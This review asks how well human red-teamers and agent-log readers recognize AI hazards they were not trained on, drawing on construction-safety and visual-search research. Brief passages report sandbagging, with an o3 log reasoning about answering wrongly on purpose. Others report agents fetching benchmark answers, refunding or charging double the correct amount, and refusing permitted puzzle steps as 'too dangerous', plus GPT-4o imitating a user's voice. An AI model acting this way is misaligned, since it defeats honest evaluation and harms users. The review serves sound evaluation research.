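# How well human red-teamers recognize hazards they were not trained to look for

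## What red-teamers look for and what an untrained hazard is

Red-teaming is the practice of probing an AI system to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. It then follows the history through Cold War simulations to the teams that the US National Security Agency used to test classified systems in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

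Red-teamers usually work from a prepared list of hazards, meaning conditions or behaviours that could cause harm. So do many evaluation staff, the people who design tests of AI systems, run them or read the results. AI systems also do harmful things that are not on the list, and a tester may have one on the screen and fail to recognize it. Hardly anyone has measured how often this happens in AI testing, but researchers in other fields, including construction safety and airport screening, have measured the same kind of lapse for years.

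### Who the testers are and what they hand in

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 red-teaming exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. The testers ranged from crowdworkers and members of the public to licensed professionals and security specialists, and they had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Inside companies, the work looks more like an ordinary office job. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, most of them on teams of four to fifteen people. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. One described a day of reading about new models and possible threats, planning and running simulated attacks, and then reporting to the departments concerned.

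Red-teamers' instructions vary in how much they specify. In 2022, Anthropic told its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and left the rest to them, while other organizations give testers defined categories of harm. Among the human exercises that Feffer and colleagues sorted by target, 21 aimed at specific kinds of harm and 5 were open-ended. The categories can be very narrow. A red-teamer at a social media platform told Ren and colleagues that the team's four members divided up a list of keywords and never discussed anything beyond it. Majumdar and colleagues think most testers look for flaws in the model itself and overlook what happens when the model, its users and the surrounding software interact.

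Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build on such models, advises starting with open-ended exploration, turning the findings into a list of harms with definitions and examples, and giving that list to the testers in later rounds. It adds that people working through the list "will likely identify new harms" but gives no figure for how likely.

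Testers hand in a set of documented cases. At OpenAI, a case usually consists of the prompt and the model's output, a category, a risk level, and notes on how the tester arrived at that level (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). A tester who sees something that fits no category has to decide that it is a finding before documenting it.

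Ahmad and colleagues also describe a chat test in which red-teamers held spoken conversations with GPT-4o, a model that can answer aloud. In some instances, the model replied in an imitation of the user's voice. The words of such a reply could be harmless, so a tester who judged only the words could have missed the problem.

Reading an agent's log is a different job. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps on its own, and its log is the record of those steps. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a case from their own work at the UK's AI Security Institute and partner organizations. They ran agents on 40 cybersecurity puzzles, ten times each. The scores were lower than they expected, so they read some of the low-scoring logs by hand. In several, the agent had declined a key step, often as "too dangerous",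 or had stopped halfway. Their first search for such cases was a small program that looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in the logs. It caught a few but missed clear refusals in other wording. The problem was a spoiled measurement rather than a danger, but no one could search for it until a person had noticed something odd and named it.

### Provoking a failure and recognizing one

Getting a system to misbehave and recognizing that it has are separate tasks, and a person can be good at the first but poor at the second. A skilled attacker may coax a model into a harmful answer and dismiss it as odd phrasing, while someone who reads logs carefully may never have written an attack.

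Published work on red-teaming focuses much more on provoking harmful responses than on recognizing them. Feffer and colleagues place 17 of the human exercises under prompting the system and 4 under evaluating its output. Results are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit a harmful response that succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use "judge" for the person or program that decides which attempts succeeded. If the judge's criteria cover only the listed harms, an attack that elicits an unlisted one counts as a failure. The attack success rate therefore doesn't measure how many unlisted harms appeared in the responses testers saw.

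For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw the job as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and cared about success rates, coverage and variety. The other two saw it as detection, which seems closer to recognition, though they scored it against harm labels fixed in advance. Neither approach tests whether a person would notice a harm that has no label.

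Even studies of people reading logs can fail to measure hazard recognition. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author checked 90 agent records for four things: whether the agent recovered from a fault, whether it really verified its work, whether the fault mattered to the answer, and whether the answer was right. The reviewer could see an automatic detector's labels and, for 67 of the 90 records, confirmed them all in one step. The reviewer and the detector agreed on whether the answer was right in 67 of 67 cases. According to the paper, this procedure favours agreement. The four questions suited the review's purpose, which was to audit the detector, but the results did not record harms outside those questions.

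People or automated tools still need to read agents' logs, because final scores leave out much of what agents do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples of behaviour found through logs. Web-browsing agents had gone to the site that hosted the benchmark's data, and customer-service agents had refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They argue that better benchmarks cannot remove the problem, because agents have already exploited scoring systems in ways the designers did not foresee.

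### Three degrees of novelty

"New" covers several situations, and the evidence for each is of a different quality.

The mildest case is a **new example of a known kind**. For example, a tester who has fraud on their list and has practised on fake bank emails sees the model write a fake parcel notice. The notice looks different from the emails, but it still belongs under fraud.

A hazard is of a **kind new to the searcher** if experts have already described it but the searcher's training left it out. For example, a content moderator trained on hate speech and violence might start reading agent logs and find that an agent fetched the answers to its own test. Specialists know this as a standard form of cheating, but the moderator has no category for it and may mistake it for resourcefulness.

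Then there are **unnamed kinds**, which nobody has described yet. One can give examples only in hindsight.

An untrained hazard is one outside the categories that a person's training or instructions cover. Kinds new to the searcher and unnamed kinds both qualify, but the fake parcel notice does not.

Whether a hazard counts as untrained depends on how broadly its category is defined. Ahmad and colleagues present the voice imitation in GPT-4o as a novel risk, but also link it to impersonation and fraud, which experts had worried about for years. A tester whose list included "impersonation" might have seen it as a surprising new example, while it would have been unfamiliar to a tester whose list had only "hateful content" and "dangerous instructions". Any study of untrained hazards therefore has to make clear how much its test hazards differ from the ones it trained people on.

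Recognition of unnamed kinds of hazard is harder to measure. Counting the hazards a person missed requires an answer key, which is a record of which cases contain a hazard, made independently of the person being tested. Nobody can enter a hazard in the key without recognizing it first. Even if an examiner invents a wholly original hazard and plants it in the material, its kind is already known to at least one expert and new only to the searcher. Studies with an answer key can therefore measure only recognition of new examples and of kinds new to the searcher.

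Once someone discovers a new kind of failure, researchers can go back to old logs that contain it and count how many readers missed it at the time. This count covers only hazards that someone eventually found, which were probably the easier ones to find. For the rest, the best available substitute is a held-out category, a kind of hazard that the examiner knows well but deliberately leaves out of the training and instructions. To the tester, it looks much like a kind nobody has named, since neither comes with a label. Tests using this substitute may still overstate how well people recognize unfamiliar hazards, because testers may have heard from the news or a colleague about a hazard that experts have discussed for years.

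### Hits, misses and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of the hazards present that a person reports, and the miss rate is the share that the person fails to report. Someone who flags every case has a hit rate of 100% without recognizing any hazards, so measuring recognition also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the person reports as hazardous.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of the senses, combines these figures. In the version that *Beyond detection rate* sets out for research on sustained attention, the observer places each case somewhere on a single scale of evidence. Hazardous cases tend to land higher on it than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The observer picks a cut-off and reports everything above it. That cut-off is the response criterion: how much evidence a person needs before reporting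 a hazard. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups, or how well the person tells hazardous from harmless cases whatever the cut-off. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z is, in the wording of *Mistaking imagination for reality*, "the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution". In plainer terms, z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, such that this percentage of the curve lies below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The criterion has a formula too, c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a positive value means a cautious reporter.

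Take two invented testers, Ana and Ben. Each reads the same 200 transcripts, of which 100 contain a hazard.

| | Hazards reported (of 100) | Harmless cases reported (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 10 | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 80 | 40 | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 | −0.29 |

Ana and Ben both have a hit rate of 80%, but Ben reaches his by flagging more freely. If Ana flagged as freely as Ben, with 40 false alarms, she would get about 97 hits at her current sensitivity. A report that gave only hit and miss rates would rank them as equals.

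The same distinction shows whether an aid to testers works. A prompt such as "report anything unusual" may raise the hit rate just by loosening everyone's criterion. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) accounts for this in its test of AI monitors, which are models that read agents' logs. For each benchmark, it uses 50 records that warrant telling the user something and 50 that do not. Its evidence-grounded method raised the hit rate in all nine comparisons and lowered the false alarm rate in eight, a pattern that a looser criterion cannot produce.

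Recognition errors also affect figures that seem to measure only provocation. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate equals the judge's hit rate times the true share of successful attacks, plus the judge's false alarm rate times the share that fail. In their illustration, half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

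Applying this method to untrained hazards raises two difficulties. First, a tester may find none of them, and z(0%) is minus infinity. Researchers correct for this by adding half a case to the count, as *Mistaking imagination for reality* does, but in a short test the result then depends a good deal on the correction. Second, someone who reads transcripts for hateful language judges each case by how hateful it is, and an agent that doubles a refund scores no higher on that scale than an agent that does its job. The reader's d′ for that hazard is therefore close to zero. Urging the reader to flag more cases would increase hits and false alarms at the same rate, because the reader would still have no reason to look at the refund.

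### The comparison with occupational safety

Most of the relevant measurements come from studies of workplaces where people get hurt. These studies have features that AI testing mostly lacks. Their subjects have had safety training and often have years of experience on the job. The hazards are real, shown on site or in photographs, and a panel of experts can agree beforehand on which ones are present. Researchers can then calculate the share of hazards that people miss, which is substantial even for trained construction workers.

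Hazards in an agent's log can be harder to spot than an unguarded edge or a frayed cable, which is visible to someone who looks in the right place. A log can run to thousands of steps, as Kirgis and colleagues note, and the harm may lie in one figure that is wrong only because of an instruction many pages earlier.

Red-teaming also involves an adversary, whereas nobody arranges the scaffolding on a building site to fool the inspector. Red-teamers play the adversary themselves, and the system under test may not behave straightforwardly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

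The dangers of construction change slowly. Falls, electricity and moving vehicles have been on the list for generations, so a good list remains useful for a long time. By contrast, Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* advises repeating an exercise even if only the system's standing instructions have changed, because nobody can predict the effect without testing.

All three differences suggest that AI testers would miss more hazards than construction workers do. However, red-teamers might miss fewer because looking for hazards is their only task, while construction workers must also build. Since nobody knows how these influences combine, a miss rate from construction cannot serve as an estimate for AI testing. The causes of the misses are more likely to carry over, because people bring their attention, memory and habits to any job.

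## How many hazards trained workers miss

Published estimates of the share of hazards that trained workers miss range from about 10% to more than half, and none come from studies of people testing AI systems. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Some researchers showed people pictures, others checked paperwork, and each used a different list of the hazards present.

### How researchers measure a miss rate

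In most of the studies, workers look at photographs and name every hazard they notice, and researchers check the answers against a list. Albert, Pandit and Patil (2020), in *Focus on the fatal-four*, used 16 photographs taken on American building sites during an earlier project. A panel of 17 safety professionals, with over 300 years of combined experience, had listed the hazards in each. One photograph had eight, including a sharp saw blade, concrete dust, an uneven surface and passing vehicles. A worker who names two of the eight has a hit rate of 25% and a miss rate of 75%.

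Researchers can also score each hazard instead of each person, using the share of workers who report it. In an example from *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (Uddin, Albert and colleagues, 2020), 27 of the 34 workers who looked at the same picture reported the danger of being close to a mobile machine, a hit rate of 79%.

Photographs put nobody at risk and let everyone judge the same scene, but they are flat, silent and still. In *Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction*, Perlman, Sacks and Barak (2014) gave some of their 61 subjects photographs and construction documents, while the others toured a virtual building site in a room with images on three sides. The virtual tour group correctly identified more hazards. Albert and colleagues defend photographs by citing earlier research in which scores on pictures correlated strongly with scores on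 real sites. That correlation means that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, but everyone could still miss more hazards in pictures than on site.

The ratio also leaves out false alarms, which can make it misleading. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) gives an example from AI models that judge photographs of workers near heavy machinery. On one set of images, a model called Qwen flagged 93% of the dangerous scenes but also 89% of the safe ones. Its d′ is about 0.25, little better than guessing.

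Without a false alarm rate, the published miss rates for human workers don't separate hazards the workers failed to notice from hazards they noticed but didn't think worth mentioning. A worker who sees the concrete dust and doesn't mention it gets the same score as one who never noticed it.

### Hazards missing from the list

Hazards that both the experts and the workers overlook aren't counted as misses, so the measured miss rate is too low.

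The share of hazards that workers appear to miss depends on the list used to score them. *Feasibility and acceptability of hazard prediction training for potential hazard prevention* (2025) describes a small exercise at a provincial hospital in Laos, where the nursing department listed 20 potential hazards in photographs of places such as patient rooms and a corridor. Participants found 11 of them (55%). They also pointed out five that the department had not listed, including two on a medicine shelf for which it had listed none. Adding those five to the list would raise the participants' score to 16 out of 25 (64%). Counting any hazards that both groups overlooked would lower it by an unknown amount.

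Albert and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by adding the hazards that workers reported to those the panel had found, and reported a total of 120. Uddin and colleagues, who used the same pictures, also report 120 but attribute all of them to the original panel. Either the workers reported no hazards that the panel had missed, or one of the papers describes the list imprecisely.

There is a way to estimate how many hazards nobody listed, which biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some animals, tag them, release them and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, then the first catch was probably about half of the population. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this to two companies competing for a contract with the UK Ministry of Defence. Each company had drawn up its own list of hazards for the same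 piece of vehicle-mounted equipment, and an independent safety auditor matched the entries. The formula is

estimated total = (hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2) ÷ hazards on both lists

The two companies competed in the assessment phase of the procurement. Halfway through it, they had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, for a total of 64 different hazards. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap (46 × 40 ÷ 22) gives an estimate of about 84 hazards, which implies that about 20 were on neither list. The first company had found 72% of the hazards that anyone had listed, but only 55% of the estimated total. These were experienced safety engineers, but they still missed some ordinary hazards. One company had overlooked excessive vibration, and the other had overlooked poor ventilation.

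By the end of the phase, after the ministry had dropped some planned features, the two companies' lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total was 47, one more than the companies had found between them. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two of the others, one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues attributed part of this disagreement to differences between the two designs.

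The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But both companies used the same safety standard, a similar method of analysis, checklists and their experience of similar projects. People who search in similar ways tend to find and overlook the same hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method is therefore weakest for hazards that nobody was trained to look for, because both lists can omit them and still agree perfectly.

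### Figures from four countries

In their review of earlier research, Albert and colleagues write that workers may miss up to 33.5% of hazards in the UK, up to 57% in Australia and Israel, and over 50% in the United States. The tests behind these figures differ too much to rank the countries.

The British figure comes from documents rather than from workers looking at a scene. For *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006), Carter and Smith analysed method statements, which set out how a crew will do a job and what could go wrong. They compared the hazards in each statement with those it should have contained, given current knowledge. The statements included at most 89.9% of the hazards for a project in the nuclear industry, 72.8% for a railway project and 66.5% for one that combined railway and general construction work, so they omitted at least 10%, 27% and 34%. At most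 6.7% of the statements on any project included every hazard.

A person writing a method statement has time to think and can consult earlier documents, but has to foresee hazards instead of seeing them. Later authors have confused these two tasks. *Hazard Recognition and Risk Perception Skills among Union Electricians*, by Jazayeri and Dadi (2020), reports in its abstract that only 6.7% of construction foremen could identify all the hazards on a site. This looks like Carter and Smith's figure for documents, misapplied to people.

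The Australian figure comes from *Mining workers ability to identify hazards using a picture survey* (Bahn, 2013), which tested 54 people whom an underground mining contractor in Western Australia had just hired. They had spent the day in safety induction and were due to start work underground the next morning. The contractor supplied six pictures of its own worksites. The list of hazards to find had ten for each picture, a limit the contractor considered enough to show competence, and Bahn grants that the pictures may have contained more.

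On average, the recruits found 26 of the 60 hazards and missed the other 57%. Their scores ranged from 4 to 60, with both extremes coming from people who had never worked in mining. Recruits with six to ten years in the industry averaged about 34, so a newcomer's perfect score raises some doubt about how strictly the scoring matched answers to the list. Five recruits found no hazards in at least one picture.

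Other authors have since used the 57% figure well beyond mining. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives "up to 57%" as an estimate for construction. If the number comes from Bahn, it is the average share of hazards missed by recruits on their induction day, a third of whom were new to the industry. It is not an upper limit, since the lowest scorer missed 93%.

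In the Israeli study, Perlman and colleagues tested construction superintendents, who run sites from day to day. Even those with many years of experience failed to identify all the hazards, and neither experience nor hours of safety training was associated with better scores.

In *Hazard Recognition and Risk Perception Among Union Electricians*, Jazayeri (2019) used photographs to test 67 apprentices and journeymen (electricians past their apprenticeship) in the United States. According to Jazayeri's article with Dadi, the photographs showed leading hazards of the electrical trade. Apprentices and journeymen recognized hazards about equally well, and both groups did worse than the experts. Electricians train for electrical hazards, so unfamiliar subject matter does not explain the misses.

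Albert, Jeelani and Han (2020), in *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals*, tested students heading into management before and after a training programme. They cite an American estimate that over 40% of hazards go unrecognized on typical sites, and research in which engineers, managers and supervisors also did poorly.

In 2025, *Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation* reported on thirty students, thirty novice nurses and thirty experienced nurses who searched a mock hospital room where examiners had planted 11 hazards. Most noticed the obvious problems, such as a clamped urine bag or food beside a patient who was not allowed to eat, but many did not notice hazards that took two steps of reasoning. For example, one patient was still receiving acetaminophen, a painkiller that can damage the liver, although a test had shown raised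 liver enzymes. Another was on a blood thinner and had a full wound drain, a possible sign of bleeding.

In these cases, each fact is in plain view and harmless by itself, and the hazard comes from the combination. The same can happen in a customer-service agent's log, where an 80-dollar refund looks normal until the reader compares it with the 40 dollars the customer paid. No one has measured whether log readers miss such combinations as often as nurses do, but the nursing result is a reason to expect that they miss them more often than they miss openly abusive replies.

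### Trained and less-trained categories

Albert, Pandit and Patil compared hazards that workers' training emphasized with hazards it did not emphasize, a distinction missing from the figures so far. They relied on the fact that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, promotes a programme on the "fatal four" hazards: falls, being struck by an object or vehicle, being caught in or between things (including a collapsing trench), and electrocution. Together these accounted for about 70% of the more than 13,000 fatal construction incidents between 2003 and 2015. OSHA-authorized trainers must cover them, and many employers and unions use the same material.

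The researchers recruited 287 workers in 57 crews, each from a different project. The workers were aged 19 to 65, had 1 to 40 years of experience in construction, and included plumbers, carpenters and welders. Managers at every site confirmed that workers could get training on the four categories. Each worker received two of the 16 pictures at random and named aloud all the hazards they saw. The researchers and a second panel, of four safety professionals, sorted the 120 hazards, placing 75 in the four categories and 45 outside them. The 45 included burns from welding sparks, silica dust, fumes, awkward postures and sharp objects.

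Most pictures had only a few hazards outside the four categories, and one had none, so Albert and colleagues pooled each crew's answers. On average, crews recognized 57% of the hazards in the four categories and 18% of the rest. (This 57% is a hit rate, unlike the 57% from the Australian mine.) The best crew found 94% of the hazards in the four categories, but no crew found more than 44% of the others.

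The gap was also consistent across crews. Albert and colleagues compared the two scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between pairs by size and checks whether they tend to go in the same direction. Their test statistic, 6.567, is the highest that 57 pairs can normally produce, so every crew did better on the four categories.

A crew's score is closer to an average of its members' individual results than to what they would find by searching one scene together. Each worker picked two pictures at random, so members of a crew often looked at different ones.

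Even in the categories that the training stressed, crews missed 43% of the hazards, and more than a third of crews found fewer than half. If AI testers are at all similar, they may miss a harm even when it is on their list.

Uddin and colleagues sorted hazards by the kind of energy that could injure someone, such as gravity for a fall or chemical energy for toxic fumes. They excluded mechanical, biological and sound hazards because the pictures contained only one or two of each. This left 115 hazards. They calculated the share of viewers who reported each hazard, then averaged these shares within each category.

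| Energy source | Hazards on the list | Average hit rate | Standard deviation between hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 46 | 60% | 27 points |
| Electrical | 9 | 44% | 33 points |
| Temperature | 10 | 43% | 40 points |
| Motion | 27 | 43% | 29 points |
| Pressure | 5 | 15% | 24 points |
| Chemical | 13 | 9% | 7 points |
| Radiation | 5 | 5% | 5 points |

Statistically, the categories fall into two groups. Gravity, electrical, temperature and motion hazards did not differ reliably from one another, and neither did pressure, chemical and radiation hazards, but each category in the upper group beat each one in the lower. The averages for the small categories are rough. With five hazards and a standard deviation of 24 points, the 95% confidence interval for pressure runs from zero to about 45%. (The paper prints its lower limit as 14.87%, apparently having lost a minus sign.)

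These results and the earlier ones almost certainly come from the same data. Both papers describe 287 workers from 57 American workplaces, 16 pictures, a panel of 17 professionals, 120 hazards and two random pictures per worker, and Albert, Pandit and Patil co-wrote both. The papers are best counted as one study that sorts the same answers in two ways. Uddin and colleagues add detail about which hazards workers missed, but no independent evidence that other workers would miss them too.

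### Whether training explains the gap

The simplest explanation is that workers find the hazards their courses teach them to find. Falls count as gravity hazards, most struck-by hazards as motion hazards, and electrocution as an electrical hazard, and these are three of the four categories with high hit rates. The time courses spend on each subject also fits this explanation. The 10-hour OSHA course in WVU Extension's *Training Outline* spends 75 minutes on falls and 55 minutes on each of the other three subjects, four hours in total, compared with half an hour on health hazards.

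Comparing each crew with itself also rules out some other explanations. An experienced or careful crew might do better than others on everything, but that would not create a gap between its own two scores.

The study compares the same workers on both sets of hazards, but the 45 hazards outside the four categories may be harder to notice. A photograph can show an open edge, but not ultraviolet light from welding or the smell of fumes. *The Energy Wheel*, an article in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor that draws on the work of safety researcher Matthew Hallowell, lists gravity and motion among the hazards that are easy to see and understand, and pressure and chemical hazards among those that take more mental effort.

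Workers also have trouble recognizing hazards when they are not looking at photographs. *Risk perception, barriers, and working safely with silica dust in construction* (2025) reviews interviews in which workers said they relied partly on their senses to judge chemical risks. It also cites a study in which plastics workers usually underestimated their exposure to chemicals. Albert, Jeelani and Han note that people may fail to recognize hazards that cause no immediate injury, such as welding fumes. They describe an eye-tracking recording of someone who looked directly at a welding operation but did not report the fumes.

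Workers could also produce this gap by stopping their search early. Albert, Jeelani and Han cite evidence that workers often stop after naming a few generic hazards, such as trips and falls. The pictures that Uddin and colleagues used had about seven scored hazards each, and judging from the study's averages, workers reported roughly three. A worker who stopped after naming the open edge, the ladder and the forklift would get no credit for silica dust, even if they knew it was a hazard.

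OSHA chose the four categories because they cause the most deaths, and workers hear about fatal accidents from colleagues and the news whether or not they take a course. A worker with no formal training might therefore show part of the same gap. Every site in the study offered the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

Workers recognized temperature hazards as often as motion hazards, although the fatal-four programme does not stress temperature. Uddin and colleagues note this exception to the training explanation themselves. It is a weak counterexample, because the average covers only ten temperature hazards and has a standard deviation of 40 points, meaning that workers recognized some of them very often and others hardly ever. It still suggests that something other than the course subject makes a hazard easy to recognize.

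The pressure category, which had a hit rate of 15%, may include a hazard that the training stresses. Uddin and colleagues count unstable soil in a trench as a pressure hazard, and Albert and colleagues place the collapse of an excavation among the fatal four.

It is also unclear how much training the workers had. Site managers confirmed that courses were offered, but the researchers did not report who had taken them or what each person remembered. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, trainers need not test students on the fatal-four material. If many of the workers had skipped or forgotten the course, the gap could understate how much effective training helps. The 10-hour course also included some training on the remaining hazards. OSHA describes it as covering a variety of safety and health hazards, and it includes a half-hour on health.

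Albert and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish a cause, and write only that training may explain part of the difference. Training probably does contribute, but the data don't show how many of the 39 percentage points it accounts for. The 82% miss rate outside the four categories is for hazards that workers were trained on less, many of which were also harder to see, so it is not a miss rate for untrained hazards.

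A fairer comparison would pair hazards that are equally visible. For example, a steel beam that might fall on someone belongs to the fatal four, while a beam that sticks out at head height does not. If workers reported the first much more often than the second, poor visibility would be an unlikely explanation. Both papers report averages for whole categories, which can't be used for this comparison. Even with such pairs, workers might have learned about falling beams mostly from experience rather than training, so the cleanest test is an experiment that gives different people different training and then shows them the same hazards.

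## Why people overlook what they are not searching for

Psychologists have studied for decades why people often miss things in plain view. Most of their evidence comes from visual search, the task of finding a target among other items in a picture, a scan or a display of letters. Much less comes from reading.

### A search from start to finish

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) offers a single model for a family of mistakes known as "looked but failed to see" errors. The phrase comes from road safety research, because drivers often insist after a collision that they looked towards the motorcyclist or pedestrian but did not see them. People make such errors even when they know exactly what they are looking for. When they search for a letter T among Ls, they typically miss 5–10% of the Ts, although the letters stay on the screen until they answer.

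Suppose an inspector is checking a photograph of a building site for fall hazards. At the edge of the picture, a mason is cutting stone in a cloud of silica dust, which is not on the inspector's list.

The inspector begins by looking for open edges, ladders and missing guardrails, because those are the hazards they have in mind. Wolfe and colleagues think some misses may happen because the searcher forgets part of the list or does not recall it in time, so the inspector could overlook even a listed hazard. The dust was never on the inspector's list, so they were not looking for it.

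The inspector then attends to things that resemble these targets. Someone looking for a white number 3 attends to white items and passes over most of the others. Vision scientists call this guidance, and it usually saves time. In the photograph, it leads the inspector to look at the roofline and the scaffold rather than the mason.

If the eyes do land near the mason, they rest there for only about a quarter of a second. In an example from Wolfe and colleagues, a person can recognize any one of about 17 letters near the point of gaze. At a plausible rate of 20 items a second, the person can identify only four or five of them before the eyes move on. People don't notice this limit because they get a rough impression of the whole scene at once, so they believe they have seen whatever was there.

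Next, the inspector has to judge what the dust cloud is. In the model, evidence builds up separately for each thing an item might be, until one possibility reaches a threshold. A specific, familiar target reaches it quickly. A member of a broad category takes longer, and something unlisted that might still matter takes longer still. If nothing reaches its threshold within a time limit, the searcher drops the item and looks at another, so the inspector can look straight at the dust and move on before recognizing it as a danger.

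The evidence for this timer comes from an experiment in which people searched for three specific objects, such as one particular shoe, and three categories, such as any fruit. Wolfe et al. (2017) used the task to model incidental findings in the laboratory. These are medically important things that a radiologist may come across while looking for something else. When the specific objects were much more common than the category members, people missed the category members seven times as often. Nothing suggested that they looked at the category members less. Wolfe and colleagues infer that people had learned to move on sooner because they recognized the specific objects quickly and often.

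Red-teamers' lists can also mix narrow entries, such as "instructions for making explosives", with a broad one, such as "other harmful behaviour". If the result carries over, testers who often find the narrow kinds will spend too little time on anything that fits only the broad one.

The inspector eventually stops looking because the search seems complete or because continuing no longer seems worthwhile. Once the inspector has written down three fall hazards, the photograph seems fully searched.

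### Unexpected objects

In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video of two teams passing balls and counted the passes made by the team in white. About half failed to report a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attending to something else.

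*Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of radiologists' mistakes, describes a version of this experiment that Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe ran on experts in 2013. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five CT scans of the chest for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

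Twenty of the 24 radiologists searching lung images for nodules did not report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of these 20 looked directly at it, so their failure came after they had looked. Wolfe and colleagues note that nodules are small, round and white, while the gorilla was large and dark, so the radiologists' expertise may have guided their attention to everything around it. They would also have needed a great deal of evidence to conclude that there was a gorilla in a lung.

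*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices who did the same task noticed the gorilla. Medical training therefore did not cause the blindness. It may have reduced it slightly, although the only evidence for this is the four experts who noticed the gorilla.

A gorilla is not a medical finding, so a radiologist can ignore one without harm. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identifies five papers on the subject in radiology, including some later experiments in which the unexpected object was clinically important, such as a large breast mass.

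A broader task does not remove the problem either. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study in which Pammer and colleagues showed people photographs taken from inside a car and asked whether each scene was safe to drive in. Ten percent did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report an adult or child standing close to it. The participants were looking for road hazards in general, without a list of specific ones. But they had only 1.5 seconds per picture and might have done better with more time.

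Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, dispute the assumption in all these experiments that people who report nothing saw nothing. Participants are usually asked whether they noticed anything unusual, and someone with a faint impression may say "no" to be safe or to avoid having to describe it. To separate what people saw from what they were willing to report, the researchers ran five experiments with more than 25,000 people, each of whom was shown at most one unexpected object.

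In the simplest experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared off to one side for a fifth of a second, and 28.6% of people said afterwards they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had noticed nothing, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

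In the largest experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the walls of a display. For three quarters of them, a coloured shape also crossed the display for five seconds. The rest were shown no shape, so that the researchers could measure false alarms. Of the people shown a shape, 71% reported it, while 7.2% of those shown none reported one. That makes d′ about 2.0 and the criterion c 0.45, so people as a group were cautious about reporting a shape. Those who had denied seeing the shape were still slightly better than chance at identifying its colour and form, but not its position.

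The remaining sensitivity was small, with a d′ of 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for form. At those levels, a person with no bias towards one answer would be right about 52% and 55% of the time. Because these are group results, they can't show whether everyone had a faint impression or a few people had a clear one. Nartker and colleagues have a good case that people who say they noticed nothing may still have seen something. But an examiner would recover little by asking again, and the follow-up questions told people that something had appeared and which feature to judge, which nobody can do for a hazard that has not yet been recognized.

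One of the five experiments also shows how strongly the assigned task affects what people miss. Some people counted the bounces of black squares and others counted those of white squares, while the unexpected shape could be either colour. Among people counting squares of the same colour as the shape, 29% missed it, compared with 87% of those counting squares of the other colour.

### Rare targets

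People are much more likely to miss a target when its prevalence, the share of inspected cases that contain it, is low. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Most earlier laboratory experiments had put a target in at least half of the displays. In North American breast cancer screening, however, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

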